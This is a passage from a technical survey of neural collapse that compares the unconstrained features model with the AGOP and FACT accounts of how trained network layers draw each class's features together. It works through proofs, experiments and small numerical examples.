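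Rangamani and Unal trained eight-layer fully connected networks to imitate the control of simulated robots, a ResNet-18 to predict speed and steering from driving images, and a ResNet-34 to estimate age from photographs of faces. In every network, all four conditions held at once in several layers near the output. When the targets had low rank, the networks learned that rank. The researchers conclude from further experiments that weight decay is necessary for this kind of collapse.

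The difference from cross-entropy probably arises because the gradient of squared error vanishes once the network fits its targets, and without weight decay nothing then shrinks the directions that the fit doesn't need. However, low rank in regression doesn't distinguish between the two accounts, because the AGOP of a linear predictor with $t$ outputs also has rank at most $t$.

Neural collapse can require weight decay within a narrow range. In *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, Rupa (2026) trained fully connected networks and ResNet-20s on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 200 epochs (passes through the training data) of cross-entropy followed by squared error. Both too little and too much weight decay prevented collapse. With the Adam optimizer, 0.0005 or more was too much. The switch to squared error also mattered. In 600 epochs of cross-entropy alone, the NC1 ratio never fell below 0.076,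 although training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 10.

Rupa's main finding is that, for a given type of network and dataset, the last-layer feature vectors have nearly the same average length when the ratio first falls below a fixed threshold. This length varied by less than 8% between runs and hardly depended on depth, width or weight decay, which only changed how soon the network got there. The activation function did affect the length. When Rupa multiplied the features by 0.3 or by 3 midway through training, their length returned to the same value.

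This fits the unconstrained features model. In the one-layer version with weak penalties, the length of a collapsed feature vector depends on the ratio $\lambda_W/\lambda_H$ of the two penalties and hardly at all on their size. The evidence comes from small networks, mostly with three random seeds per setting, and Rupa describes the length as a landmark of the collapsed state, not as its cause.

### The objection that the model ignores the data

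The unconstrained features model contains labels but no inputs, so assigning the CIFAR-10 labels at random leaves its optimal solution the same up to the order of the columns. The penalty on the features is also a crude substitute for weight decay, because it treats features of the same length equally, whether the missing layers could compute them easily or only with enormous weights. Beaglehole and colleagues use this objection to argue for the AGOP. Researchers who work with the model share the objection, and it has led several of them to prove collapse for complete networks.

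Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024), in *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, considered networks of nonlinear layers followed by at least two linear ones, with squared error. Collapse at the input of the last layer follows because the network nearly fits the labels and neighbouring linear layers are nearly balanced ($W_{l+1}^\top W_{l+1} \approx W_lW_l^\top$). For example, suppose both conditions hold exactly and $W_L = (1, 0)$, so the output depends only on the first of two feature coordinates. Examples from the same class have the same output, so they share the first coordinate. Balance makes $W_{L-1}W_{L-1}^\top$ equal to the matrix with 1 in the top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the second row of $W_{L-1}$ is zero, and so is the second coordinate of every feature vector. Balance therefore rules out feature differences that would not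 affect the output.

They prove that gradient descent with weight decay reaches both conditions under strong assumptions. The first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples, and layer widths must not increase from the second layer on. The nonlinearity must be smooth with a slope that never reaches zero, which excludes ReLU but allows close approximations to it. The initial weights must be large everywhere except in the second layer.

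Perpendicular class means require further conditions. If the linear layers together stretch some directions up to $c$ times as much as others, balance reduces this ratio to about $c^{1/L_2}$ in the last layer, where $L_2$ is the number of linear layers. For $c = 100$, the ratio is 10 with two linear layers and 1.6 with ten. This is consistent with the low-rank solutions above because, with squared error, a stack of linear layers has no ReLU to restore lost directions and so must keep all $K$ directions.

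Balance also relates $W^\top W$ to a power of the AGOP, as in the linear networks discussed earlier. Weight decay therefore produces both collapse and this relation in the layers where Jacot and colleagues prove collapse.

Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, study two architectures in current use, residual networks and transformers. In both, each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it, and a normalization layer fixes the lengths of the vectors. For blocks with one weight matrix in their fully connected part and a fixed weight decay, they prove that the globally optimal networks approach the optima of an unconstrained features model as the number of blocks grows. With cross-entropy or squared error, those optima are fully collapsed. The only condition on the data is that identical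 inputs have identical labels. Text can violate this condition, since the same words may continue in different ways.

Adding up the squared weights suggests why weight decay constrains the features less as depth grows. If each of $L$ blocks moves the features $1/L$ of the way with weights of size about $1/L$, the squared weights add up to about $1/L$, which tends to zero. With two weight matrices per block, each needs a size of about $1/\sqrt L$, and the sum no longer shrinks. For that case, the theorem requires the weight decay to vanish as depth grows. Only the last weight matrix then has a significant penalty, so weight decay no longer favors features with fewer directions than classes.

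This result answers the objection for the best possible network but not for the one that training finds. Jacot and colleagues analyze training, but their result requires a first layer with 50,000 neurons for a dataset of 50,000 images. Zangrando and colleagues also prove that collapse in all intermediate layers is optimal for ordinary feedforward networks, under the same requirement on the first layer. They leave that layer's weights out of the penalty and require the features to have rank at least $K$, which excludes the solutions with lower regularized loss by assumption. In all three cases, the network is so wide or so deep that it can map any training example to any features, so the content of the images doesn't matter. That justifies the unconstrained features model for very large networks but doesn't explain collapse in smaller ones.

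The input data do shape the outcome in a much smaller network. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min, Zhu and Vidal, 2025) analyses a two-layer ReLU network trained with cross-entropy, infinitely small steps and no weight decay. The hidden width only has to be at least $K$. The data are orthogonally separable, which means that two inputs have a positive inner product if they share a label and a negative one otherwise. Training starts from very small weights, with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights equal in length and some further conditions on their directions.

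Early in training, while the weights are tiny, neurons align with the data of particular classes, which makes the features of different classes perpendicular. Later, gradient descent's bias toward a large margin draws the features of each class onto a single ray, but their lengths still differ. The length of an example's feature vector is proportional to the inner product of its input with the direction that best separates its class from zero. Suppose each of two classes has one example at length 1 and another at length 2, on perpendicular rays. The NC1 ratio is then 0.22, and it reaches zero only after every feature vector is rescaled to length one.

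Here the collapsed features still reflect the geometry of the inputs, which cannot happen in any version of the unconstrained features model. But the condition on the data is hard to meet. Pixel brightness is never negative, so two raw images cannot have a negative inner product. Even after centring, photographs of different animals can easily resemble each other more than two photographs of the same animal. Min and colleagues report that simple real data satisfy the condition approximately, and that networks trained on such data match the theorem.

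## Whether weight matrices do the collapsing in trained networks

Deep RFM collapses its classes through an explicit AGOP step that ordinary networks lack. In an ordinary layer, either the weight matrix or the ReLU could draw the examples of a class together. Beaglehole and colleagues measured how much each contributes in conventionally trained networks. If the weight matrix causes most of the collapse, trained networks resemble Deep RFM in that respect, but one must still show that the weight matrix acts as the AGOP would.

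### Splitting a layer

With the singular value decomposition $W = USV^\top$, a layer first multiplies its input by $SV^\top$, then by $U$, and then applies the ReLU. Beaglehole and colleagues computed the NC1 ratio on the layer's input, after $SV^\top$, and after $U$ and the ReLU together. Grouping $U$ with the ReLU is harmless because $U$ alone cannot change the ratio. If the features have covariance $\Sigma$ before multiplication by $U$, they have covariance $U\Sigma U^\top$ afterwards. Since $U^\top U = I$,

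$$\operatorname{tr}(U\Sigma U^\top) = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma U^\top U) = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma).$$

This holds for both the within-class and between-class covariance, so their ratio stays the same. Any change between the first two measurements therefore comes from $SV^\top$, and any change between the last two comes from the ReLU.

By the same rule, the NC1 ratio right after multiplication by $W$ is

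$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top W\,\Sigma_W)}{\operatorname{tr}(W^\top W\,\Sigma_B)},$$

where $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the covariances of the layer's input. The neural feature matrix $W^\top W$ and the incoming data determine it completely.

$U$ does affect what the ReLU does next, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. For instance, two examples at (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 apart. The ReLU moves the second to (1, 0), which halves the distance. If $U$ first rotates both points by 45 degrees, they land at about (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0), and the ReLU does not change them.

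### The experiment

Beaglehole and colleagues trained three kinds of network on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN: a fully connected network (MLP) with five hidden layers, and a VGG-11 and a ResNet18 whose classifiers they replaced with five fully connected layers. Each of these fully connected layers had 512 neurons, a ReLU and no bias terms. They used squared error loss and mini-batch stochastic gradient descent, scaled the initial weights of the intermediate layers by 0.2 or 0.3, trained for 300 to 600 epochs, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

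In all nine combinations of architecture and dataset, $SV^\top$ produced most of the drop in the NC1 ratio, and the ReLU barely changed it. Beaglehole and colleagues show this in plots and say $SV^\top$ accounts for the majority of the drop, but they don't give a percentage.

The small initial weights probably contribute to this result. Suppose training raises a layer's stretch along a useful direction to 2 but leaves its stretch unchanged along a direction that the prediction does not need. If the initial stretch is 1, the layer leaves a quarter as much variance along the unneeded direction as along the useful one, relative to its input. If the initial stretch is 0.2, it leaves a hundredth as much. Starting with small weights and increasing the stretch only along useful directions would thus produce weight matrices that suppress differences within classes, whatever process selects those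 directions. The listed training settings include no weight decay, so an explanation based on weight norms would have to rely on this kind of implicit preference.

### How the nonlinearity contributes

The split assigns each change in the NC1 ratio to the operation during which it happens, which can hide a contribution made earlier. In the first example of neural collapse, class 1 lies at 1 and 3, and class 2 at −1 and −3. Suppose a second input coordinate that always equals 1 acts as a bias. No linear map of this input can change the ratio of 0.25, because every output is a multiple of the original number plus a constant. Two layers can collapse the classes completely if the first weight matrix computes $x + 1$ and $x - 1$, and the second subtracts one result from the other after the ReLU.

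| Stage | Class 1 | Class 2 | NC1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 and 3 | −1 and −3 | 0.25 |
| After the first weight matrix | (2, 0) and (4, 2) | (0, −2) and (−2, −4) | 0.25 |
| After the ReLU | (2, 0) and (4, 2) | (0, 0) and (0, 0) | 0.40 |
| After the second weight matrix | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The second weight matrix accounts for the entire fall in the ratio, and the ReLU raises the ratio. Without the ReLU, however, the second matrix could not have reduced the ratio at all. Beaglehole and colleagues acknowledge that without a nonlinearity, the network could not fit the data or learn suitable features, and collapse would not occur. The experiment shows the step at which examples of a class come together, but the weight matrix at that step depends on the nonlinear layers before it.

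Other researchers give the nonlinearity the leading role. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, call it crucial, because their measure of class separation hardly changes under linear maps. They use the separation fuzziness,

$$D = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}),$$

where $\Sigma_B^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $\Sigma_B$, which inverts the matrix along the directions where class means differ and is zero along all others. If $\Sigma_B$ had full rank, any invertible linear map would leave $D$ exactly the same. With ten classes it has rank nine at most, so a linear map can change $D$, as the second weight matrix does in the table, where $D$ falls from 0.32 to 0.

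The two measures can give very different results. Suppose two classes have means at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their members deviate from the mean by ±0.2 in the first coordinate and ±1 in the second. The NC1 ratio is 1.04 and $D$ is 0.04. A weight matrix that shrinks the second coordinate tenfold reduces the NC1 ratio to 0.05 but leaves $D$ at 0.04, because the class means do not differ along the second coordinate. In a layer with 512 neurons and ten classes, $D$ ignores within-class variation along at least 503 directions.

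Much of the weight matrices' effect in the experiment may therefore come from damping directions along which the class means do not differ. The AGOP account predicts this damping, but weight decay also causes it, as does the balance between neighbouring layers from which Jacot and colleagues derive collapse.

### From the weight matrices to the AGOP

The split attributes the fall in the NC1 ratio to $W^\top W$. Beaglehole and colleagues rely on the neural feature ansatz to attribute it to the AGOP. They measured the correlation between $W^\top W$ and the square root of the AGOP, averaged over layers and seeds. It was 0.74 ± 0.17 (mean ± one standard deviation) for the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 ± 0.13 for the MLP on MNIST. They would expect a correlation of at most about 0.04 by chance.

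The figure of 0.04 describes two single random eigenvectors of length 512, whose inner product is typically about $1/\sqrt{512}$. The chance level for whole matrices is different and depends on how many directions each matrix uses. For a matrix $A$, the effective rank $r_A = (\operatorname{tr} A)^2/\|A\|_F^2$ counts those directions, weighted by their strength. Two matrices $A$ and $B$ of size $d$ with no negative eigenvalues and unrelated eigenvectors have an expected correlation of about

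$$\frac{\sqrt{r_A\, r_B}}{d}.$$

With $d = 512$ and an effective rank of 10, the expected correlation is 0.02. The neural feature matrices of two unrelated random 512 × 512 Gaussian weight matrices have an effective rank of about 256 and an expected correlation of 0.5. Layers trained from small initial weights are probably much closer to the low-rank case, so 0.74 very likely reflects real agreement. The correlation in the same network before training would be a fairer baseline than 0.04.

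The agreement is also far from complete. At a correlation of 0.74, a linear fit to the entries of one matrix explains 55% of the variance in the entries of the other. At 0.57, one standard deviation lower for the ResNet, it explains about a third.

These shares describe matrix entries and give little information about collapse. Suppose that in a 512-dimensional layer, the only nonzero entry of $W^\top W$ is a 1 in the first diagonal position, and the square root of the AGOP has the same 1 plus a 0.91 in the second diagonal position. The correlation between the two matrices is 0.74. If the class means lie at 1 and −1 on the first coordinate and the members of each class lie at 1 and −1 on the second, the NC1 ratio starts at 1. The actual weight matrix reduces it to zero, while a weight matrix built from the AGOP reduces it only to 0.91.

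Real layers may not behave this badly, though the correlation does not rule it out. Beaglehole and colleagues show that $SV^\top$ produces most of the NC1 reduction, but they do not measure how much of it the AGOP alone would produce, or how much of the singular spectrum the AGOP matches. They have five layers in each of nine combinations, so one could at least check whether the layers that agree best with the AGOP also reduce the ratio most.

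Trained networks and Deep RFM also differ in the exponent. The measured correlations use $s = 1/2$, so even a correlation of one would mean that a trained layer applies the fourth root of the AGOP, a weaker reweighting than the square root that collapses classes in Deep RFM.

### Where the class means separate

Beaglehole and colleagues found strong progress toward NC2, the equal spacing of class means, only in the last layer. In deep RFM, by contrast, the theorem leads to perpendicular class means in every later layer. They attribute the difference to initialization, and say that earlier reports of NC2 in intermediate layers, by Rangamani and colleagues and by Parker and colleagues, came from networks with large initial weights. The ansatz holds most consistently with small initial weights, where the low-rank bias keeps the class means from filling all the directions that NC2 requires. This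 fits the proofs that, with enough classes and layers, lower-rank solutions have a smaller regularized loss than full collapse.

The exponent may be another reason. Suppose the linear predictor $f(x) = \beta^\top x$ reproduces every training label, and the fourth root of its AGOP is applied to the data instead of the square root. Differences within a class still vanish, because $\beta^\top$ maps them to zero, but the inner products between the class means become the entries of $(\beta^\top\beta)^{-1/2}$ instead of ones and zeros. If there are three classes and the columns of $\beta$ are perpendicular, with the third four times as long as the others, the third class mean is half as long as the other two. A network that satisfied the ansatz exactly with $s = 1/2$ could therefore show full within-class collapse without NC2, at least in the linear case.

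Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, found nearly the reverse of the small-initialization pattern. They trained a fully connected network with layers of 4,096 neurons, a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on five image datasets, using squared error and a weak weight decay of 0.00001. Almost all the reduction in within-class variability happened in the shallower layers. The angles between class means, by contrast, kept approaching their ideal values through all the layers. The pattern was largely the same with two other activation functions in place of the ReLU. The exception was CIFAR-100, where training did not noticeably reduce within-class variability.

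Parker and colleagues report the optimizer, loss and weight decay but not the initialization scale, so the label "large initialization" comes from Beaglehole and colleagues. Parker and colleagues also used a version of separation fuzziness divided by the number of classes, while Beaglehole and colleagues used the ratio of traces, so the two studies differ in measurement as well as training. Since Parker and colleagues measured features only after the activation function, their results cannot show whether the weights or the nonlinearity caused the collapse.

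He and Su describe yet another pattern, in which $D$ falls by the same factor at every layer:

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0.$$

In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the fuzziness halved about every three and a half layers. By the last hidden layer it was about 2% of its value on the raw images. Before training, the fuzziness could rise with depth. The regular decline across layers appeared by epoch 100, before the final collapse, as the last layer's fuzziness did not settle until after epoch 400.

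Beaglehole and colleagues cite this law as consistent with the exponential decline in Deep RFM, but the comparison is loose. The main networks of He and Su had 100 neurons per layer and trained on 1,000 images reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, with a weight decay of 0.0005. They used batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's inputs using the average and spread over a batch of examples, and the law disappeared without it. By contrast, in the fully connected layers that Beaglehole and colleagues analysed, a ReLU directly follows each weight matrix, with no batch normalization in between. For each optimizer, He and Su kept the learning rate that gave the closest fit to the law, so their correlations of −0.997 or stronger between depth and the logarithm of $D$ come partly from selection. The law was less clear in a ResNet18 and did not appear in the language model BERT.

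A decline in within-class variability with depth is not specific to the AGOP. In *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022) study a relative of the unconstrained features model in which the features minimize the usual loss plus a penalty for moving away from given starting features. They prove that within-class variability falls when the penalty is strong, in which case the minimization amounts to one small gradient step on the loss. If the starting features are those of the previous layer, variability declines gradually through the network, although the model contains no AGOP and no input data.

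The depth-wise measurements therefore all show trained layers gradually separating the classes, but they differ on where each part of collapse happens. Neither He and Su nor Parker and colleagues measured the AGOP. Repeating the singular-value split while raising the initial weights from 0.2 to full scale could connect the findings. If the AGOP drives within-class collapse, the contribution of $SV^\top$ should shrink as the correlation with the AGOP falls. If $SV^\top$ keeps its share while the correlation falls, the weight matrices can collapse classes without resembling the AGOP.

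### The missing intervention

A more direct test would put the AGOP in the place of the weights. Beaglehole and colleagues did not report one for trained networks. The simplest version needs no new training, because the NC1 ratio after a weight matrix depends only on $W^\top W$ and the two covariances. One could replace $W^\top W$ in the formula with another matrix $G$ and compare the results:

| Matrix $G$ in place of $W^\top W$ | What the comparison would measure |
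|---|---|
| Square root of the AGOP | How much of the reduction the AGOP reproduces |
| Eigenvectors of the AGOP, eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ | Whether a shortfall comes from the directions or from their strengths |
| Random eigenvectors, eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ | The reduction due to low rank alone, which should be close to none |
| Projection onto the directions between class means | Whether the AGOP does better than any matrix aligned with the classes |

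The last comparison matters because almost any matrix that favours the directions between class means will lower the ratio. If such a projection matches $W^\top W$ as well as the AGOP does, the AGOP's success provides little evidence about the mechanism.

To see the effect on later layers, one would run the modified network. The replacement

$$W' = c\,UV^\top G^{1/2}$$

has $cUV^\top$ in front so that it keeps the original rotation, which the later layers need, and the constant $c$ matches the overall size of $W$. If the ansatz held exactly, $W'$ would equal $W$. Replacing the five layers one after another and recording the NC1 ratio and the training accuracy would show whether small mismatches accumulate.

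Removing the AGOP's leading directions from $W$ is harder to interpret, because the prediction depends most on those directions. Removing them destroys differences between classes and so raises the ratio almost by definition. Keeping only those directions is more informative. If the ratio then falls as far as it does with the full matrix, the AGOP's leading directions are the ones that matter. If it falls much further, the actual weights retain variation that the AGOP would discard.

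A successful replacement in a finished network would still leave a loophole. The gradient with respect to a layer's input passes back through that layer's own weights, so the AGOP has the form

$$\text{AGOP} = W^\top B\, W,$$

where $B$ is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's output before the ReLU. If $W$ ignores a direction, the AGOP ignores it too, whatever caused $W$ to do so. An AGOP computed after training therefore inherits part of the collapsing ability of the weights it is meant to explain.

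Interventions during training avoid this problem. One could overwrite each hidden weight matrix with $W'$ at regular intervals from the start, so that gradient descent sets only the last layer and the rotations, much as the deep version of lin-RFM does for linear networks. If classes collapse at the usual rate, the AGOP is sufficient. To test whether it is necessary, one could penalize the correlation between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP and train until the network fits its labels. If classes still collapse, that would be strong evidence against the AGOP as the mechanism. If they don't collapse while training accuracy stays at 100%, that would be the strongest evidence so far for the AGOP as the mechanism in an ordinary network.

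## Whether the outer product causes the structure or accompanies it

Without such interventions, the agreement between $W^\top W$ and the AGOP has two possible explanations. The layers of a trained network may reweight their input by the AGOP, or some other condition may determine $W^\top W$, with the AGOP merely similar to it. Boix-Adsera and colleagues investigate the second possibility by deriving an exact formula for $W^\top W$ at the point where training stops and working out when the AGOP resembles it.

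### The Features at Convergence Theorem

Take one weight matrix $W$ and let $h_i$ be the vector that reaches it from training example $i$. The rest of the network can have any form, as long as $W$ acts only by multiplying $h_i$. Let $\delta_i$ be the slope of the example's loss with respect to the product $Wh_i$, and let $\nabla_h \ell_i$ be its slope with respect to $h_i$. With $N$ examples and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the derivation takes four lines:

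$$
\begin{aligned}
0 &= \lambda W + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \delta_i\, h_i^\top && \text{(zero gradient)}\\
0 &= \lambda W^\top W + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i W^\top \delta_i\, h_i^\top && \text{(multiply by } W^\top\text{)}\\
0 &= \lambda W^\top W + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla_h \ell_i\, h_i^\top && \text{(chain rule)}\\
W^\top W &= -\frac{1}{N\lambda}\sum_i \nabla_h \ell_i\, h_i^\top && \text{(rearrange)}
\end{aligned}
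$$

The right-hand side of the last line is the FACT matrix. Zangrando and colleagues derived low rank from the condition in the first line.

A network with one weight per layer, $f(x) = awx$, illustrates the formula. Let the only training example be $x = 1$ with target 1, let the loss be half the squared error, and let $\lambda = 0.1$. Training stops at $a^2 = w^2 = 0.9$, where the output is 0.9 and the error is −0.1. The slope of the loss with respect to the input is $-0.1 \times aw = -0.09$, so FACT is $0.09/0.1 = 0.9$, which is $w^2$. The AGOP is $(aw)^2 = 0.81$, and its square root is also 0.9, so this example cannot distinguish FACT from the square root of the AGOP.

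The AGOP and FACT both average over the training examples, and both contain gradients that pass back through $W$. The AGOP multiplies the output gradients by themselves, so each example contributes in proportion to the squared size of its gradients. FACT multiplies the loss gradient by the layer's input. The loss gradient is the output gradient weighted by the remaining error, so an example the network fits perfectly contributes nothing to FACT. FACT has no exponent to tune and no free scale, but it requires weight decay and need not be symmetric away from a stationary point.

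FACT ties low rank to collapse more directly than the AGOP does. Zangrando and colleagues' argument implies that $W^\top W$ has rank at most ten when ten classes collapse. The AGOP has one term for each pair of collapsed class and output, so with ten outputs its definition alone would allow a rank as high as 100.

FACT does not identify a cause either, because every stationary point satisfies it, including the useless one where all weights are zero. A close match between FACT and $W^\top W$ in a trained network therefore shows that training has converged, but gives little information about how the network got there.

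### Networks and kernel machines compared

Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using squared error and a weight decay of 0.0001. The layers had 1,024 neurons for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The initial weights had the standard scale, whereas Beaglehole and colleagues used a reduced one. At convergence, averaged over five runs, FACT generally correlated more strongly with $W^\top W$ than the AGOP did. It also correlated more strongly than a candidate from Ziyin and colleagues that multiplies the loss gradients by themselves. The paper plots these correlations but does not list their values.

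On CIFAR-10, the correlation between FACT and $W^\top W$ stayed low for most of training, then rose sharply until it was nearly perfect. Boix-Adsera and colleagues call this a potential limitation for studying how features evolve. It is a serious limitation for the question of cause, because the FACT identity doesn't yet hold in the first epochs and so isn't what shapes the weights then.

FACT also replaces the AGOP in a version of the recursive feature machine. FACT is not symmetric during the loop, so the reweighting matrix is $W = (\text{FACT}\,\text{FACT}^\top)^{1/4}$. A second variant takes a geometric average with the previous round to make the loop more stable. All four methods in the table use the Laplace kernel on the same 120 tabular datasets.

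| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reweighting by FACT | 85.22% |
| Reweighting by FACT, with geometric averaging | 84.99% |
| Reweighting by the AGOP | 85.10% |
| Kernel regression without reweighting | 83.71% |

Reweighting adds 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to accuracy, and the choice of matrix changes the result by about 0.1 points in either direction. The original recursive feature machine's good accuracy is therefore no evidence that the AGOP in particular is the right matrix.

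Two artificial tasks give similar results. In the first, the inputs have 50 coordinates, each positive or negative, and the label depends on the sign of the product of two, three or four of them. Both methods put their weight on the relevant coordinates within five rounds, and their matrices look very similar. The second task is addition modulo 61, with half of all pairs used for training. Both methods reach 100% test accuracy after a delay (grokking). Both learn matrices made of circulant blocks, in which each row is the previous one shifted by one place, but the two methods learn different matrices. These results therefore don't favor the AGOP over the other method, or one set of features over another.

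### Why the two matrices usually agree

For kernels that depend on an inner product, the similarity has a simple algebraic explanation. Let the kernel be $k(x^\top M x')$ with $M = W^\top W$, so that the predictor is $f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j\, k(x_j^\top M x)$. Its gradient at $x$ is

$$\nabla f(x) = \sum_j k'(x_j^\top M x)\; M x_j\, \alpha_j^\top .$$

Multiplying this by its own transpose and averaging gives the AGOP. For FACT one more fact is needed: kernel regression with penalty $\lambda$ leaves an error of exactly $-N\lambda\,\alpha_i$ on example $i$. Substituting this into the loss gradients cancels the factor $N\lambda$. Writing $S_{ij} = k'(x_i^\top M x_j)$ for the table of kernel slopes, the results are

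$$\text{AGOP} = \sum_{i,j} \left(\tfrac{1}{N} S^2\right)_{ij} M x_i\, \alpha_i^\top \alpha_j\, x_j^\top M, \qquad \text{FACT}\cdot M = \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}\; M x_i\, \alpha_i^\top \alpha_j\, x_j^\top M .$$

The two sums run over the same outer products and differ only in how they weight each pair of examples. FACT uses the slope table $S$, and the AGOP uses its square divided by $N$. Both weights tend to be large for pairs that lie close together after the reweighting.

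This also explains the exponent $s = 1/2$ in the neural feature ansatz. At a converged solution FACT equals $M$, so $\text{FACT}\cdot M = M^2$ and $M = (\text{FACT}\cdot M)^{1/2}$. If the two sets of weights are proportional, then $M \propto \text{AGOP}^{1/2}$, which is the ansatz. The FACT loop with geometric averaging likewise reduces to $M_{t+1} = (\text{FACT}_t M_t)^{1/2}$, and the usual loop's update, $M_{t+1} = \text{AGOP}_t^{1/2}$, is in this sense a proxy for it.

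The proxy's quality depends on $S$. With a linear kernel, every slope is 1, so the two tables are identical and the AGOP equals $\text{FACT}\cdot M$. The tables are also proportional if slopes are equal within classes and zero between classes, and the classes have the same size. If the classes instead have 90 and 10 examples, the tables are not proportional, because FACT weights pairs from both classes equally while the AGOP gives pairs from the large class nine times the weight of pairs from the small one.

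Boix-Adsera and colleagues checked the proportionality on addition modulo 61. For 1,000 pairs of training examples at the end of the FACT loop, a linear fit between the two weights had an $R^2$ of 0.987. This check covers one task at one point in the run. The algebra doesn't cover the Laplace kernel used in the tabular experiments, because that kernel depends on distances, and no comparable derivation exists for deep ReLU networks. Where it applies, the result favours the second explanation, that stationarity under a weight penalty determines $W^\top W$ and the AGOP resembles it because of how kernels measure similarity.

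### Where the ansatz fails

If the AGOP only tracks the weights, it should be possible to separate them. Boix-Adsera and colleagues construct a case in which the two nearly part company altogether. The inputs have four coordinates and the target is

$$y = \tau\, x_1 x_2 + x_3 x_4 ,$$

with a small $\tau$. Almost every input is the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0). With a small probability $p$, each coordinate is instead drawn at random from 0, 1 and 2. A two-layer network whose neurons square their input can represent the target exactly.

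At the common point the output has slope $\tau$ along $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no slope along $x_3$ and $x_4$, so the AGOP consists almost entirely of the first two coordinates. The weights must produce a coefficient of 1 for $x_3x_4$ but only $\tau$ for $x_1x_2$, and weight decay keeps the weights for each term as small as its coefficient allows. With $\tau = 0.02$ and $p = 0.00001$, the smallest weights that compute the target give $W^\top W$ diagonal entries of 0.79 for $x_3$ and $x_4$ and 0.058 for $x_1$ and $x_2$. The order is reversed in the AGOP, where the entries are about 0.000017 for $x_3$ and $x_4$ and 0.0004 for $x_1$ and $x_2$.

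Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained a network with 10 hidden neurons on this problem for a million steps, with a weight decay of 0.00001. FACT reached a cosine similarity of 0.994 with $W^\top W$, while the AGOP stayed below 0.068. The exponent matters at these settings, since for the smallest exact weights the similarity is about 0.08 with the AGOP itself and 0.24 with its square root. They prove that, for any exponent, suitable choices of $\tau$, $p$ and $\lambda$ make the similarity arbitrarily close to zero. The proof uses extreme values, and for a bound of 0.1 its formulas give $p = 10^{-8}$ and a weight decay of $10^{-40}$.

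This example weakens the AGOP account of low rank. The AGOP is close to rank one here, so it correctly indicates a matrix with few strong directions, but the directions it gives are wrong. The example is weaker evidence against the account of collapse, because the task is regression and has no classes. It does imply that reweighting by the AGOP can bring rare inputs that need different predictions close together, while the trained weights keep them apart.

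A milder failure comes from Tansley and colleagues, and it needs no rare inputs. The target is $[x_1]_+ + [x_2]_+$, where $[x]_+$ is the ReLU, and the data fall equally often in each of the four quadrants. A ReLU network with two hidden neurons and no bias terms represents this target in essentially one way, with one neuron per coordinate, so

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{AGOP} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

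The off-diagonal entries appear because both slopes equal 1 in the quadrant where both coordinates are positive. No positive power of this AGOP is proportional to the identity. But the cosine similarity between the identity and the AGOP's square root is 0.966, so a correlation of the kind usually reported would barely reveal this mismatch. Both matrices have full rank, so the example doesn't challenge the account of low rank. It does matter for collapse, because the AGOP would stretch differences along (1, 1) more than those along (1, −1), while the actual weights scale both equally.

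Tansley and colleagues point out that a wider network can compute the same function and satisfy the ansatz. Adding a third neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of zero leaves the output unchanged and makes $W^\top W$ exactly proportional to the AGOP. However, the new neuron's incoming weights receive no gradient from the loss because the neuron has no effect on the output, so weight decay shrinks them to zero. Weight decay therefore favors the network that violates the ansatz over the one that satisfies it.

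A smaller complication is that the best exponent can depend on initialization and weight decay. Tansley and colleagues trained networks with several linear layers followed by a single ReLU. With balanced initial weights, the similarity peaked at the exponent $1/L$ that their theorem predicts, whatever the weight decay, but with ordinary initial weights it peaked there only if the decay was strong enough. Boix-Adsera and colleagues found the same $1/L$ rule in fully linear networks, where FACT reached at least 0.999 at every depth without an exponent.

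Raising the AGOP to a positive power preserves exact low rank, because zero eigenvalues stay zero, but the exponent affects how much collapse a single layer can produce. Suppose the AGOP's eigenvalues for a useful and a useless direction differ by a factor of 10,000. A Deep RFM layer stretches the useful direction 100 times as much as the useless one. The first layer of a balanced five-layer linear network stretches it only 2.5 times as much, and it takes all five layers to reach 100.

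Even where proportionality fails, some of the low-rank pattern may remain. In another experiment, Tansley and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks of two to five layers, with weight decay, on targets that depend on only five directions of a 20-dimensional input. The singular values of the first weight matrix reflected this structure at every depth, more accurately with 8,192 examples than with 2,048.

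### Low rank from the loss gradient

At convergence with weight decay, $W$ is a multiple of the gradient of the unpenalized loss, so the two have the same rank. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, study that gradient at a single training step, in two-layer networks whose Gaussian inputs vary much more along one direction, the spike, than along the others.

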